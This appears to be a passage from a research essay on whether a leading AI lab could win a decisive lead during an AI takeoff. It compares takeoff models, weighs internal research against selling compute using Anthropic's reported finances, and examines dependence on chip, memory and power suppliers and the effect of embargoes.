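A software explosion can also produce only a limited lead. Even a follower that started after the leader had finished would be behind by only the progress the explosion produced. An isolated follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up six months after the leader's software reached its limit.

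One reader of the post objected that Davidson and Houlden understated how crude their estimates were. The model's functions are simple, as the reader accepted, but the process of choosing their inputs fills a paper of about 40 pages. The objection is reasonable, because the 60% looks like a measurement but mostly reflects guesses about the inputs. The work is still useful because it shows that even fairly optimistic people think compressing ten years of progress into one is unlikely.

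### The models side by side

The table includes Bostrom's and Kokotajlo's arguments for comparison. All seven rows depend on numbers that somebody chose.

| Source | Lead at the start | Length of takeoff | Copying | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's example | 6 months of calendar lag | 12 months | None | The leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the follower's AI overtakes its makers as a source of progress |
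| Kokotajlo | 0.3 to 3 years of calendar lag | Several years | Leaks stay at roughly human speed | He thinks the lead could be decisive |
| *AI 2027* | About 2 months of calendar lag by late 2027 | About 8 months between the two milestones | Theft of one model | The two sides' AIs make a deal |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 months of raw capability | 18 months | Supplies much of China's progress | The leader could stop for about a year |
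| Gan, main version | 6 months of calendar lag | 18 months | 10.6% of the gap a month | The leader could stop for 12 months, or finish with the follower at 0.36 |
| Gan, follower with equal compute | 6 months of calendar lag | 18 months | None | The leader could stop for 4.4 months, or finish with the follower at 0.61 |
| Davidson and Houlden | None assumed | Under a year for more than three years of progress (60% chance) | Not modelled | A six-month lead would be worth about 18 months or more of ordinary progress |

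The sources in the table don't establish how large an advantage must be to be decisive. Kokotajlo relied on military history. Gan tried several thresholds, from 6 to 18 months of full-speed progress, to see how each would affect an agreement between equally capable countries.

### When months are enough, and when only years would do

Current leads are months at most, and the typical leading model stays on top for only about seven weeks. On Gan's 18-month path, a follower seven weeks behind would be at about 0.65 when the leader finished, and the leader's AI would make research only about twice as productive. A leading American lab is therefore unlikely to leave its American rivals far behind with such a short lead, unless it is hiding a much longer one or the takeoff is faster than 18 months. The open-weight followers are in a weaker position because they are further behind and have less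 compute.

A lead of three to six months could be enough to win the research race outright if several conditions all hold. The takeoff would have to last no more than about three years, with compute still growing fast and most of the progress coming at the end. The leader would need much more compute than its followers, and copying would have to stay slow. The leader would also have to run at full speed, because a pause of even a few months would use up the lead. The date when AI research becomes fully automated may matter too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that if this happens by the end of 2027, software will probably drive a very fast takeoff, which raises the chance that one lab or government gains a decisive strategic advantage. It predicts a slower takeoff if full automation comes in 2035 or 2045.

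The leader needs a lead of years if the takeoff is slow and compute grows slowly with it, or if the followers have nearly as much compute. It also needs years if it wants to delay dangerous systems for long by itself. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down alone. In the group's recommended scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments both act to hold it back. A country with a six-month lead could not delay it that long by acting alone.

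The output threshold is even harder to reach. A company with Anthropic's revenue would have to double its output about ten times to produce half of the world's output. To do that within a six-month lead, it would have to double every 18 days. If it doubled once a year, the lead would have to last about ten years, even if everyone else's output stayed constant. A faster software takeoff would shorten the required lead only if physical production sped up too.

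## Is a lab's AI labour worth more inside the lab or sold to customers?

A lab can keep a lead of a few months only if it does research at full speed while its compute keeps growing. Chips running AI researchers for the lab can't serve customers at the same time, but customers' payments help buy more chips. Once its AI systems can do a researcher's job, the lab has to decide how many should work on its next model and how many should work for customers.

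### How a lab would split its chips

A lab gains by moving compute between its own research and its customers, towards whichever would get more value from the next unit, until the last unit is worth the same in both. Such a point usually exists because each extra unit adds less value than the one before. The lab runs its most promising experiments first, and customers pay most for their most urgent work.

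Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute to divide between research and sales, and the value of each use rises with the square root of the units it gets, so quadrupling the units doubles the value. If the lab values research and sales equally, it should split its compute evenly. If it values research twice as much as sales, it should put 80 units into research, and if three times as much, 90. It should still sell the other 10, because the first few units are worth a great deal to customers.

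A lab that wants profit values research for the revenue that better models will bring in later. A lab that wants the widest lead also values progress that no customer would pay for, and it has to weigh each sale against the help it gives rivals. A follower that buys access can use the leader's model to write its code, or distil the model by training its own on the outputs. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) points out that distillation can bring Anthropic revenue. A profit-seeking lab might accept that revenue for a while, but a lab that cared only about its lead would turn it down. Both would still want some sales, because revenue pays for compute.

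The rule also assumes that chips can move between uses. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). But Anthropic also warns that it may be stuck with unsuitable infrastructure if its needs change.

### Why AI labour needs partners

Because of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. Suppose one unit of the leader's compute can do 10 units of research or 4 units of factory engineering, while an outside worker can do 1 unit of either in the same time. The leader is better at both, but it gives up 2.5 units of research for each unit of engineering it does, while the outsider gives up only 1. If the leader trades between 1 and 2.5 units of research for each unit of engineering, both sides gain. The gains may be unequal, though, and if the outsider also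 works for a rival lab, the leader may end up richer but with a smaller lead.

The value of AI labour also depends on what it works with, and is highest alongside scarce things that it can't replace, such as human hands, factories, private data and physical experiments. A lab's ten-thousandth AI researcher has to wait for the same chips for its experiments as the other 9,999, but the same system might be the first good process engineer a small factory has had. Apart from the chips, most of these resources are outside the lab, in the network of specialists that Hanson thought would be expensive for any firm to leave.

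### The case for keeping it inside

People who think automating research is the most valuable use of AI labour reply that a unit of compute sold to a customer earns revenue once, while a unit spent on research can improve everything the lab does afterwards. Suppose that moving one unit from customers to research for a year makes the lab's algorithms 1% more efficient. If the lab has 400 units of compute the following year, the improvement is worth 4 units in that year alone.

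Anthropic makes the same argument to investors. It believes that the compute it devotes to internal use "compounds these gains" (Rai, 2026, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that handing more and more AI development to AI systems points, if it goes far enough, to an AI that can design and develop its own successor. It calls this possible stage "closing the loop" and cautions that it is not inevitable and might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads closing the loop as the company's core business plan and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there.

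The compounding argument is a good reason to do a lot of research but a weaker reason to sell nothing. In the example, the 1% was worth 4 units only because the lab had 400 units of compute, and a lab usually gets that much by having customers. Cunningham and colleagues add a similar loop to their model of AI research, in which economic output pays for more compute and data, which may relieve the shortages that would stall an in-house loop.

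### The case for selling it widely

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue the opposite in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). From 1988 to 2022, output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. By official estimates, private research and development (R&D) contributed about 0.2 points of that. Erdil and Barnett think public R&D added about as much again, so R&D accounts for only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more machines, buildings and other capital.

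If the aim is to raise output, they argue, AI should do the work the economy pays most for, which is ordinary labour. A 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, probably five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. The country also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. Most of the benefit of research goes to other firms, so a profit-seeking lab has even less reason to concentrate on it.

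Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI can take over research before it takes over other jobs. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six, including only one of the five most important. The other eight required things like handling samples, using instruments or directing studies. They think an AI that could do all 14 could do most other jobs too. Their view reverses the usual story, which *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* describes as an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial one.

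They accept that AI research could be a special case because advances in AI may speed up further AI research. If research effort were the only input, they would put the chance of a runaway at about even, but they expect a shortage of experiments to hold it back. They compare AI research with American manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.7. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input eventually sets a limit. If AI research had the same elasticity and relied equally on thinking and experiments, unlimited thinking with a fixed number of experiments could make it only about five times as productive.

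There is good historical evidence of what research has been worth to the whole economy, but AI research differs from medicine in an important way. Nearly all of it happens on computers, so AI's lack of hands is less of an obstacle. By September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Rai, when AI was far from taking over most ordinary jobs. Writing that code is still a long way from doing all of the research. Erdil and Barnett expected labs to make more money from ordinary office work than from models that could match Nobel laureates, and so far they look right. Much of Anthropic's growth has come from businesses that use Claude for software and office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

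The essay's argument is about economic value, so it bears more on the output threshold than on the research threshold. A lab could accept every figure in it and still reserve its AI for internal use if it cared more about being ahead than about making money. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one of its authors agreed that AI will eventually match or surpass people in virtually every field, but didn't see why that would make research the main source of value.

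### Two labs with different plans

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on time. Two labs start with 100 units of compute each. Lab A sells half of its compute every year and uses the revenue, along with money from the investors it attracts, to add 100 units a year. Lab B sells nothing, uses all its compute for research, and adds 20 units a year with investors' money.

| Year | A's total compute | A's research compute | B's research compute | A's research so far | B's research so far |
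|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 120 | 150 | 220 |
| 2 | 300 | 150 | 140 | 300 | 360 |
| 3 | 400 | 200 | 160 | 500 | 520 |
| 4 | 500 | 250 | 180 | 750 | 700 |

A does more research than B from year 2 onwards, but its cumulative total doesn't pass B's until year 4. If the breakthrough that both labs want takes 300 units of research, B reaches it about five months before A. If it takes 1,000 units, A reaches it a little over seven months before B. So trade is a better strategy than isolation only if the race is long.

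Even with diminishing returns, where research progress rises with the square root of compute, A's cumulative progress still passes B's in year 4, but only just. B's early lead is smaller, at 23% after year 1 instead of 47%. If early discoveries speed up later ones, B's early lead is worth more, and A overtakes B later or never.

The result depends heavily on how much B can raise without selling anything. A's research compute grows by 50 units a year, so if investors paid for more than 50 new units a year at B, A would never overtake it. If A instead sold half its compute for two years and then stopped, it would have 300 units for research in year 2 and would reach the 300-unit breakthrough about a month before B. A lab that wants to win might therefore do best to sell widely until the race is nearly over and then stop selling. A's customers, investors and suppliers might expect this, which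 would give them less reason to help it grow.

### What a lab gains by cutting off its customers

In Gan's model, a lab at full speed gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a lab that moved all of its customers' compute to capability research would raise that share from 50% to 95% but do research only 38% faster.

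In Gan's growth equation, the effect on his 18-month takeoff depends on whether the lab could keep buying chips without revenue.

| What the lab does at the start | Its compute doubles every | Months to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps serving customers with 45% | 6 months | 18 |
| Stops serving customers | 6 months | 14.6 |
| Stops serving customers | 12 months | 17.6 |
| Stops serving customers | Never (compute stays the same) | 23 |

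If compute keeps growing at the same rate, the closed lab finishes more than three months early. An otherwise equal rival that kept selling would then be at 0.46 on Gan's scale, so the closed lab could turn a tie into a substantial lead. If losing its revenue made the lab's compute take twice as long to double, nearly all of the gain would disappear. If its compute stopped growing, the lab would finish five months later than if it had never closed.

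Gan instead asks where a regulator who wants more safety research should get the chips, and he measures the loss in services to customers. Taking chips from customers reduces their services immediately. Taking them from capability research delays every better model, and also delays the end of research, when those chips can go to customers. If customers could use all the freed chips at once, their share would jump from 45% to 95%, and Gan finds that the chips for safety should then come from customers. If customers could use none of them, they would lose little by waiting, so research should give up some chips as well. The threshold between these two answers is a customer share of 63.5% after research ends.

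The answer also changes if capability research already takes more than about 64% of the compute, because the last chips in research then add little speed. Gan notes that, in one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those accounts, he finds, the lab loses less by taking chips from research than from customers, even if customers could use everything research frees. Part of that 73% goes to free users and internal work, so the lab's research share may be below 64%.

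### How Anthropic divides its compute

The 73% matches the accounts Anthropic published for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated the split from those accounts.

| | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
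| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute serving customers | $1.14 | $6.84 |

Of the $6.6 billion that Anthropic added to its compute spending over the year, about a fifth went to serving paying customers and about 70% went to training, research and internal use. Yet each dollar of compute that served customers brought in six times as much revenue as a year earlier, and the company says that demand exceeded its available compute. A lab following the marginal rule should therefore move compute towards customers, unless the value of its other uses has risen even more.

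Anthropic may therefore expect very large returns from its research, or it may want the lead for its own sake. It's also possible that the next dollar would earn less than the average of $6.84, since new customers may want lower prices. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the split may partly reflect old plans. It doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 is slightly better evidence that it values research highly. The company buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its capacity, and it used $5 billion of it that quarter. According to Asianet Newsable, this compute cost significantly more than compute under long contracts, and Anthropic named it as a main cause of its operating loss. Anthropic seems to have preferred paying the higher price to moving more chips from research to customers, although some research chips may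 have been unsuitable for serving customers.

Anthropic has also begun to report what its internal use of Claude would cost at customer prices. Rai reports that this figure passed the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding shares, in April 2026 and grew more than 250-fold between January and September. The actual cost is much lower, since the compute for serving customers costs only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. But if customers are waiting for capacity, the customer price is close to the revenue Anthropic gives up by using Claude internally.

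### Who pays for the research

Customers or investors have to pay for any compute a lab keeps for itself. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 figures, which come from an audited statement that reached the press. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) give Anthropic's figures. The last column shows how much of each lab's operating costs its revenue didn't cover.

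| | Revenue | Operating costs | Costs not covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $3.3 billion | 65% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $34 billion | 62% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $17 billion | 4% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $17.5 billion | 3% |

In 2025 both labs looked a little like Lab B, because investors paid for most of what they did. Anthropic now looks much more like Lab A. Its customers pay for nearly all of its research, and it has signed contracts that depend on them paying for much more. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that Anthropic will need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recover what it has promised to spend on compute.

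Investors could still fund a lab through a short period without customers. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Anthropic's compute cost about $10 billion in the third quarter. If that bill doubled every six months, as it roughly did over the year to mid-2026, compute for the 14.6 months that a closed lab needs in the table above would cost about $127 billion, excluding staff, which the cash on hand would just about cover. In Gan's slower case, where the takeoff lasts 36 months, a closed lab would need about 31 months, and its compute would cost a little over $1 trillion, about eight times Anthropic's cash.

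## Which chips, energy and equipment must the leader buy from others?

Cash helps a closed lab only if somebody has compute to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. Most suppliers behind that hardware were short of capacity in 2026, and the leader's rivals buy from them too.

### From lithography to electricity

An AI chip starts as part of a disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine prints circuits on the wafer with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The chip plant repeats this and hundreds of other steps, then cuts the wafer into processors. Packaging joins the processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep them busy. A data centre connects many thousands of the finished chips, called accelerators, and may draw as much electricity as a city.

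The table lists the main suppliers at each step and gives an example of how long new capacity takes to add. The information on EUV machines comes from IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026), the fabrication shares from The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), the memory figures from Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026), and the data on who owns data-centre compute from Epoch AI.

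| Step | Main suppliers | How long new capacity takes |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, the only maker of EUV machines | About 3 years for the first phase of its new site |
| Fabrication | TSMC (72.5% of the market for making other firms' chips), Samsung (5.9%) | About 3.5 years for TSMC's first plant in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (about 57%), with Samsung and Micron making most of the rest | 4 to 5 years for more wafers |
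| Packaging | TSMC, for most leading accelerators | About 20 months for SK Hynix's new plant for packaging memory |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, then Google, whose chips supply about a fifth of AI compute | Nvidia brings out a new generation about once a year |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own 71% of AI compute | About 2.5 years from announcement to a gigawatt at Amazon's New Carlisle site |
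| Power | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, which make most large gas turbines | About 5 years for a typical American power plant, from its request for a grid connection |

ASML plans to raise its capacity to make chipmaking machines by 30% in 2027 and by another 30% in 2028, but still expects to fall short of demand in both years, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). It sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 for about $270 million each, based on revenue reported in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

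TSMC's most advanced production lines are full. The Taiwanese analyst Lu Hsing-chih expects its plants to reach 100% of capacity by the end of 2026, so it could not increase output in 2027 by running existing plants harder. He thinks its capital spending could rise from $62 billion in 2026 to $93 billion or more in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news report *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (聯合新聞網, 2026). The report also cites the research firm Counterpoint, which found that advanced packaging was in short supply too.

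Memory may stay scarce the longest. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). In July its chief executive predicted that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history (CNA, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027*, 2026). These forecasts are weak evidence on their own, because SK Hynix gains when customers believe a shortage will last. Stronger evidence is that customers have already signed long-term agreements for over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. By late October, though, the company's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow.

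Power limits where and when a lab can use its chips. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six American grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Texas, which runs most of its grid outside the commission's authority, has paused approvals of grid connections for data centres. Such a pause delays every site still waiting for a connection but doesn't affect chips that already have power. Some companies avoid the wait by generating electricity on site, which is quicker only if they can get the turbines.

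Data centres take less time to build than most of the plants that supply them. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A leader with plenty of money can therefore build data centres faster than the industry can add the chips and memory to fill them. In the meantime, it has to take chips that would otherwise go to other buyers.

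### How much of the world's compute the leader has

In September 2026 the largest AI data center was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 946 megawatts of power for computing. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI company inside Elon Musk's SpaceX. By November Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Either site can draw more power than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI expects about one in five of its site estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

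Colossus 2 still accounts for a small part of the power needed by the world's AI chips. Those chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Colossus 2 would have been about 9% of that. In March, Musk put the world's output of AI chips at about 20 gigawatts a year. At that rate, the total would have been roughly 23 gigawatts by September, and the site's share about 4%.

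A lab uses more than one site, so its share of the world's compute is larger than a single site's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had between about 12 million and 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the time, depending on how long new chips take to install. The last column divides each developer's compute by the world total.

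| Lab | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% confidence interval | Share of the world's working AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% to 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% to 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% to 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% to 8% |
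| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% to 5% |

OpenAI had the most compute on these estimates, though the ranges overlap and Google DeepMind may have had more. The other four labs together had about 2.5 times as much as OpenAI. Under Gan's rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute, those four would do research about 1.6 times as fast as OpenAI if they pooled their chips and ideas. To cross the research threshold, OpenAI would have needed AI or methods that made its research more than 1.6 times as productive as theirs, and would have had to keep them secret.

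The leader's share of the world's compute is probably larger now. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. If both keep growing at that pace, OpenAI's share will be about 15% to 19% by the end of 2026. Anthropic may be catching up, because its spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

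A lab with 17% of the world's compute that kept growing a third faster than the total would have half of it in 2030. Epoch AI expects the leading labs' growth to slow before they use all of the world's compute. Today a lab can outgrow its suppliers by outbidding other users of AI chips, but once it has most of the chips, it can grow only as fast as the suppliers do. For the lab to keep quadrupling its compute each year, the world would then have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

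### What suppliers can do to the leader

The mildest thing a supplier can do is raise its price. The hourly rental price of an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. In the third quarter, SK Hynix kept about 80% of its record $78 billion revenue as operating profit, a margin few companies in any industry reach.

High prices matter most for the output threshold, because they move income from the leader to its suppliers. SK Hynix's revenue in those three months was about equal to Anthropic's annual run rate. Anthropic's revenue grew faster from the previous quarter, by about 47% against 32%, but SK Hynix added about $19 billion and Anthropic about $5 billion. SK Hynix also sells memory to phone and computer companies, so not all of its increase came from AI labs. To outgrow the world economy, a lab would have to outgrow suppliers whose sales rise whenever it expands.

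Suppliers can also ration chips. If rationing made the compute of Gan's leader double every 12 months instead of every six, and the leader kept serving customers, an 18-month takeoff would take about 22.5 months. The leader would lose most of a six-month lead, and the chips it couldn't buy would also help its rivals.

Amazon and Google could ration the computing power they rent to Anthropic because they also build rival models. Both companies resell Anthropic's models and own shares in it. In a draft of its stock-market filing, Anthropic warned that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). But rationing would lose Amazon and Google a huge customer and reduce the value of their shares in Anthropic, so they are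 more likely to do it if their own models fall badly behind.

A government could order suppliers to stop selling to the leader altogether. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic's filing describes its dependence on TSMC's plants in Taiwan as a significant weakness, and lists trade restrictions, tension with China, natural disasters and power cuts among the risks to its supplies. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which protects it if one of them raises prices or falls behind, but TSMC makes the most advanced chips for all four.

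### What a rich leader can do about it

A leader can sign contracts years ahead. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion through contracts that run into 2029, and to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Once all the capacity arrives, the SpaceXAI contracts alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month, which is about what Anthropic spent each month on compute from all its suppliers in the third quarter.

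Contracts of this size also make it harder for a lab to stop selling to customers and keep all its AI labour for itself, because it needs the revenue to pay its suppliers. Reuters reported that about 80% of Anthropic's planned spending of at least $518 billion either couldn't be cancelled or had to be paid even if Anthropic didn't use the capacity. Tom's Hardware estimated that the company's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, which is more than its annualised revenue in October.

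Buying enough of the supply to leave rivals short would be much harder. In October 2025 OpenAI had deals for 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, and a five-year, $300 billion partnership with Oracle, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). Those 16 gigawatts were more than all the world's AI chips used at the time. But OpenAI's data centres had only 1.9 gigawatts at the end of that year, and Anthropic signed its own huge deals in 2026. Suppliers also have a reason to refuse to sell nearly everything to one lab, because a lab that became their only large customer could dictate prices.

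A lab can also design its own accelerators. Google's parent company has the strongest position, with the equivalent of nearly 4 million H100s in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom, which helps Google make them, doubled its shipments in the third quarter of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. A lab that designs its own chips avoids paying Nvidia's profit and can tailor the chips to its models, but it still needs the same plants and memory that Nvidia's chips require.

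Suppliers also depend on the leading lab, though less than it depends on them. The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korea's exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if the American technology giants cut AI infrastructure spending. Memory makers would suffer if a leading lab collapsed, but other labs would probably buy much of the memory meant for it. A lab that lost access to TSMC would have no alternative supplier for several years.

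### Chips for China

The American limits on chip exports to China are the closest thing to a test of how losing access to foreign suppliers affects a lab. Since October 2022 the United States has barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, along with much of the equipment for making them. The rules have changed several times, and the Netherlands has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China.

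Four years later, China has no equal substitute at the leading edge of the chip supply chain. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. China's three main chip foundries had 8.5% of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7% in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). The market share is weaker evidence than the Horinger estimate, because the foundries mostly make older chips and their sales were growing. SMIC, the largest, increased its sales by 20% in that quarter alone.

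The effect on Chinese models has been much smaller. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the leading models by only about four to seven months on most measures. One explanation is that China was never fully cut off. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The United States banned their export to China in October 2023, but the ones already there kept working. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, and smugglers have brought in others. ASML still earned 23% of its equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026 by selling older types of machine to China.

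Copying is the better explanation for why Chinese labs lag only slightly despite having little compute, so China is a poor guide to what would happen to a leader that ran short of chips. A follower without enough chips can distil a stronger model and use methods that others have already tested. A leader has nobody ahead of it to copy. It would have to use its fixed stock of compute on its own failed experiments while its followers went on learning from it. An embargo that sets a Chinese lab back a few months might therefore cause a leading American lab to lose its lead.

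### What an embargo would do to a takeoff

Even if the leader depends on others for chips, it may not need many new ones by the time anyone cuts it off, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade cheaper hardware has multiplied effective compute by about 1.5 a year, higher spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, which together make about 11-fold growth a year. Under an embargo the leader would lose the first two factors, and its effective compute would triple each year instead. Growth could be faster if AI had sped up the leader's research, or slower if the research stalled for lack of compute to run experiments.

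Gan's equation shows how much the length of the takeoff matters. An embargo stops the leader's compute from doubling every six months, so only its improving AI can still speed up its research. The table assumes the embargo starts on the first day of the takeoff and the leader keeps all the chips it already has. The follower in the last column starts six months behind, copies nothing, and repeats the path the leader would have taken with normal supplies.

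| Takeoff with normal supplies | Leader under embargo, still serving customers | Leader under embargo, with customers' chips moved to research | Follower that keeps buying chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 11.8 months | 8.6 months | 15 months |
| 18 months | 31.7 months | 23 months | 24 months |
| 36 months | 121 months | 88 months | 42 months |

In a nine-month takeoff, the leader could ignore the embargo, because taking its chips back from customers would let it finish slightly sooner than it had planned with normal supplies. In an 18-month takeoff, it would have to give up its customers to finish just a month ahead of the follower. In a 36-month takeoff, it would finish almost four years after the follower. These results depend on Gan's square-root rule. If compute matters more than the rule implies, the embargo would hurt the leader sooner.

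An embargo would also take time to affect the leader's data centres. Epoch AI assumes a lag of about three months between a chip's sale and its first use, so chips already on their way would keep arriving. Suppliers or governments would first have to notice that a takeoff had begun. That could take months, since Anthropic kept its newest models in 2026 internal for roughly three to five months before release, which would be a large part of a nine-month takeoff.

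This reply is much weaker for a lab that rents its chips. An embargo on new chips leaves the installed ones running, but a cloud company could cut off the lab's access to them, or a government could order it to. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have almost no compute, however good their algorithms were. Their contracts offer some protection against a supplier acting alone, but little against a government. Google and SpaceXAI own most of the compute they use, so somebody would have to seize their data centres or cut the power to stop them.

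Better algorithms also help less with the output threshold. A leader that finished its research under an embargo would have an excellent AI but a fixed number of chips to run it on. To put that AI to work across the economy, it would need many more chips, along with the goods the AI designed, and suppliers could still refuse to sell them.

### Chip plants and power plants of their own

SpaceX, which owns a leading lab, is building a chip plant called Terafab with Tesla in Grimes County, Texas. Construction of the first phase, worth $16.8 billion, started in October 2026, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). The companies plan to make, package and test chips on the same site, for Tesla's robots and self-driving cars and for SpaceX's planned data centres in space. Earlier documents put the cost at $55 billion,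 possibly rising to $119 billion with later expansion. Musk insists that his companies will build and run the plant themselves, though he hasn't ruled out leasing parts of it to TSMC.

Terafab won't make SpaceXAI independent of suppliers soon. When Musk announced the project in March, he gave no date for the first chips and said his companies would keep buying from TSMC, Samsung and Micron, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*. Intel is a partner in the project, and ASML counts Terafab among its customers. Musk's eventual target is up to a terawatt of chips a year, about 50 times his estimate of what the world made. If chip production could grow only at the 30% a year that ASML plans, a 50-fold increase would take about 15 years. Better designs and upgraded machines would shorten that, but even with its own chip plant, SpaceXAI would still depend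 on ASML, which has no competitor.

Upgrades to chipmaking machines need no new buildings, so they may be where a leader's AI could help soonest. ASML earned about 28% of its third-quarter revenue from servicing and upgrading machines its customers already had. An AI that found a way to print more wafers on existing machines could raise output within months. But the leader doesn't own those machines, so it would have to give the improvement to ASML or TSMC, and its rivals would soon be buying the extra chips.

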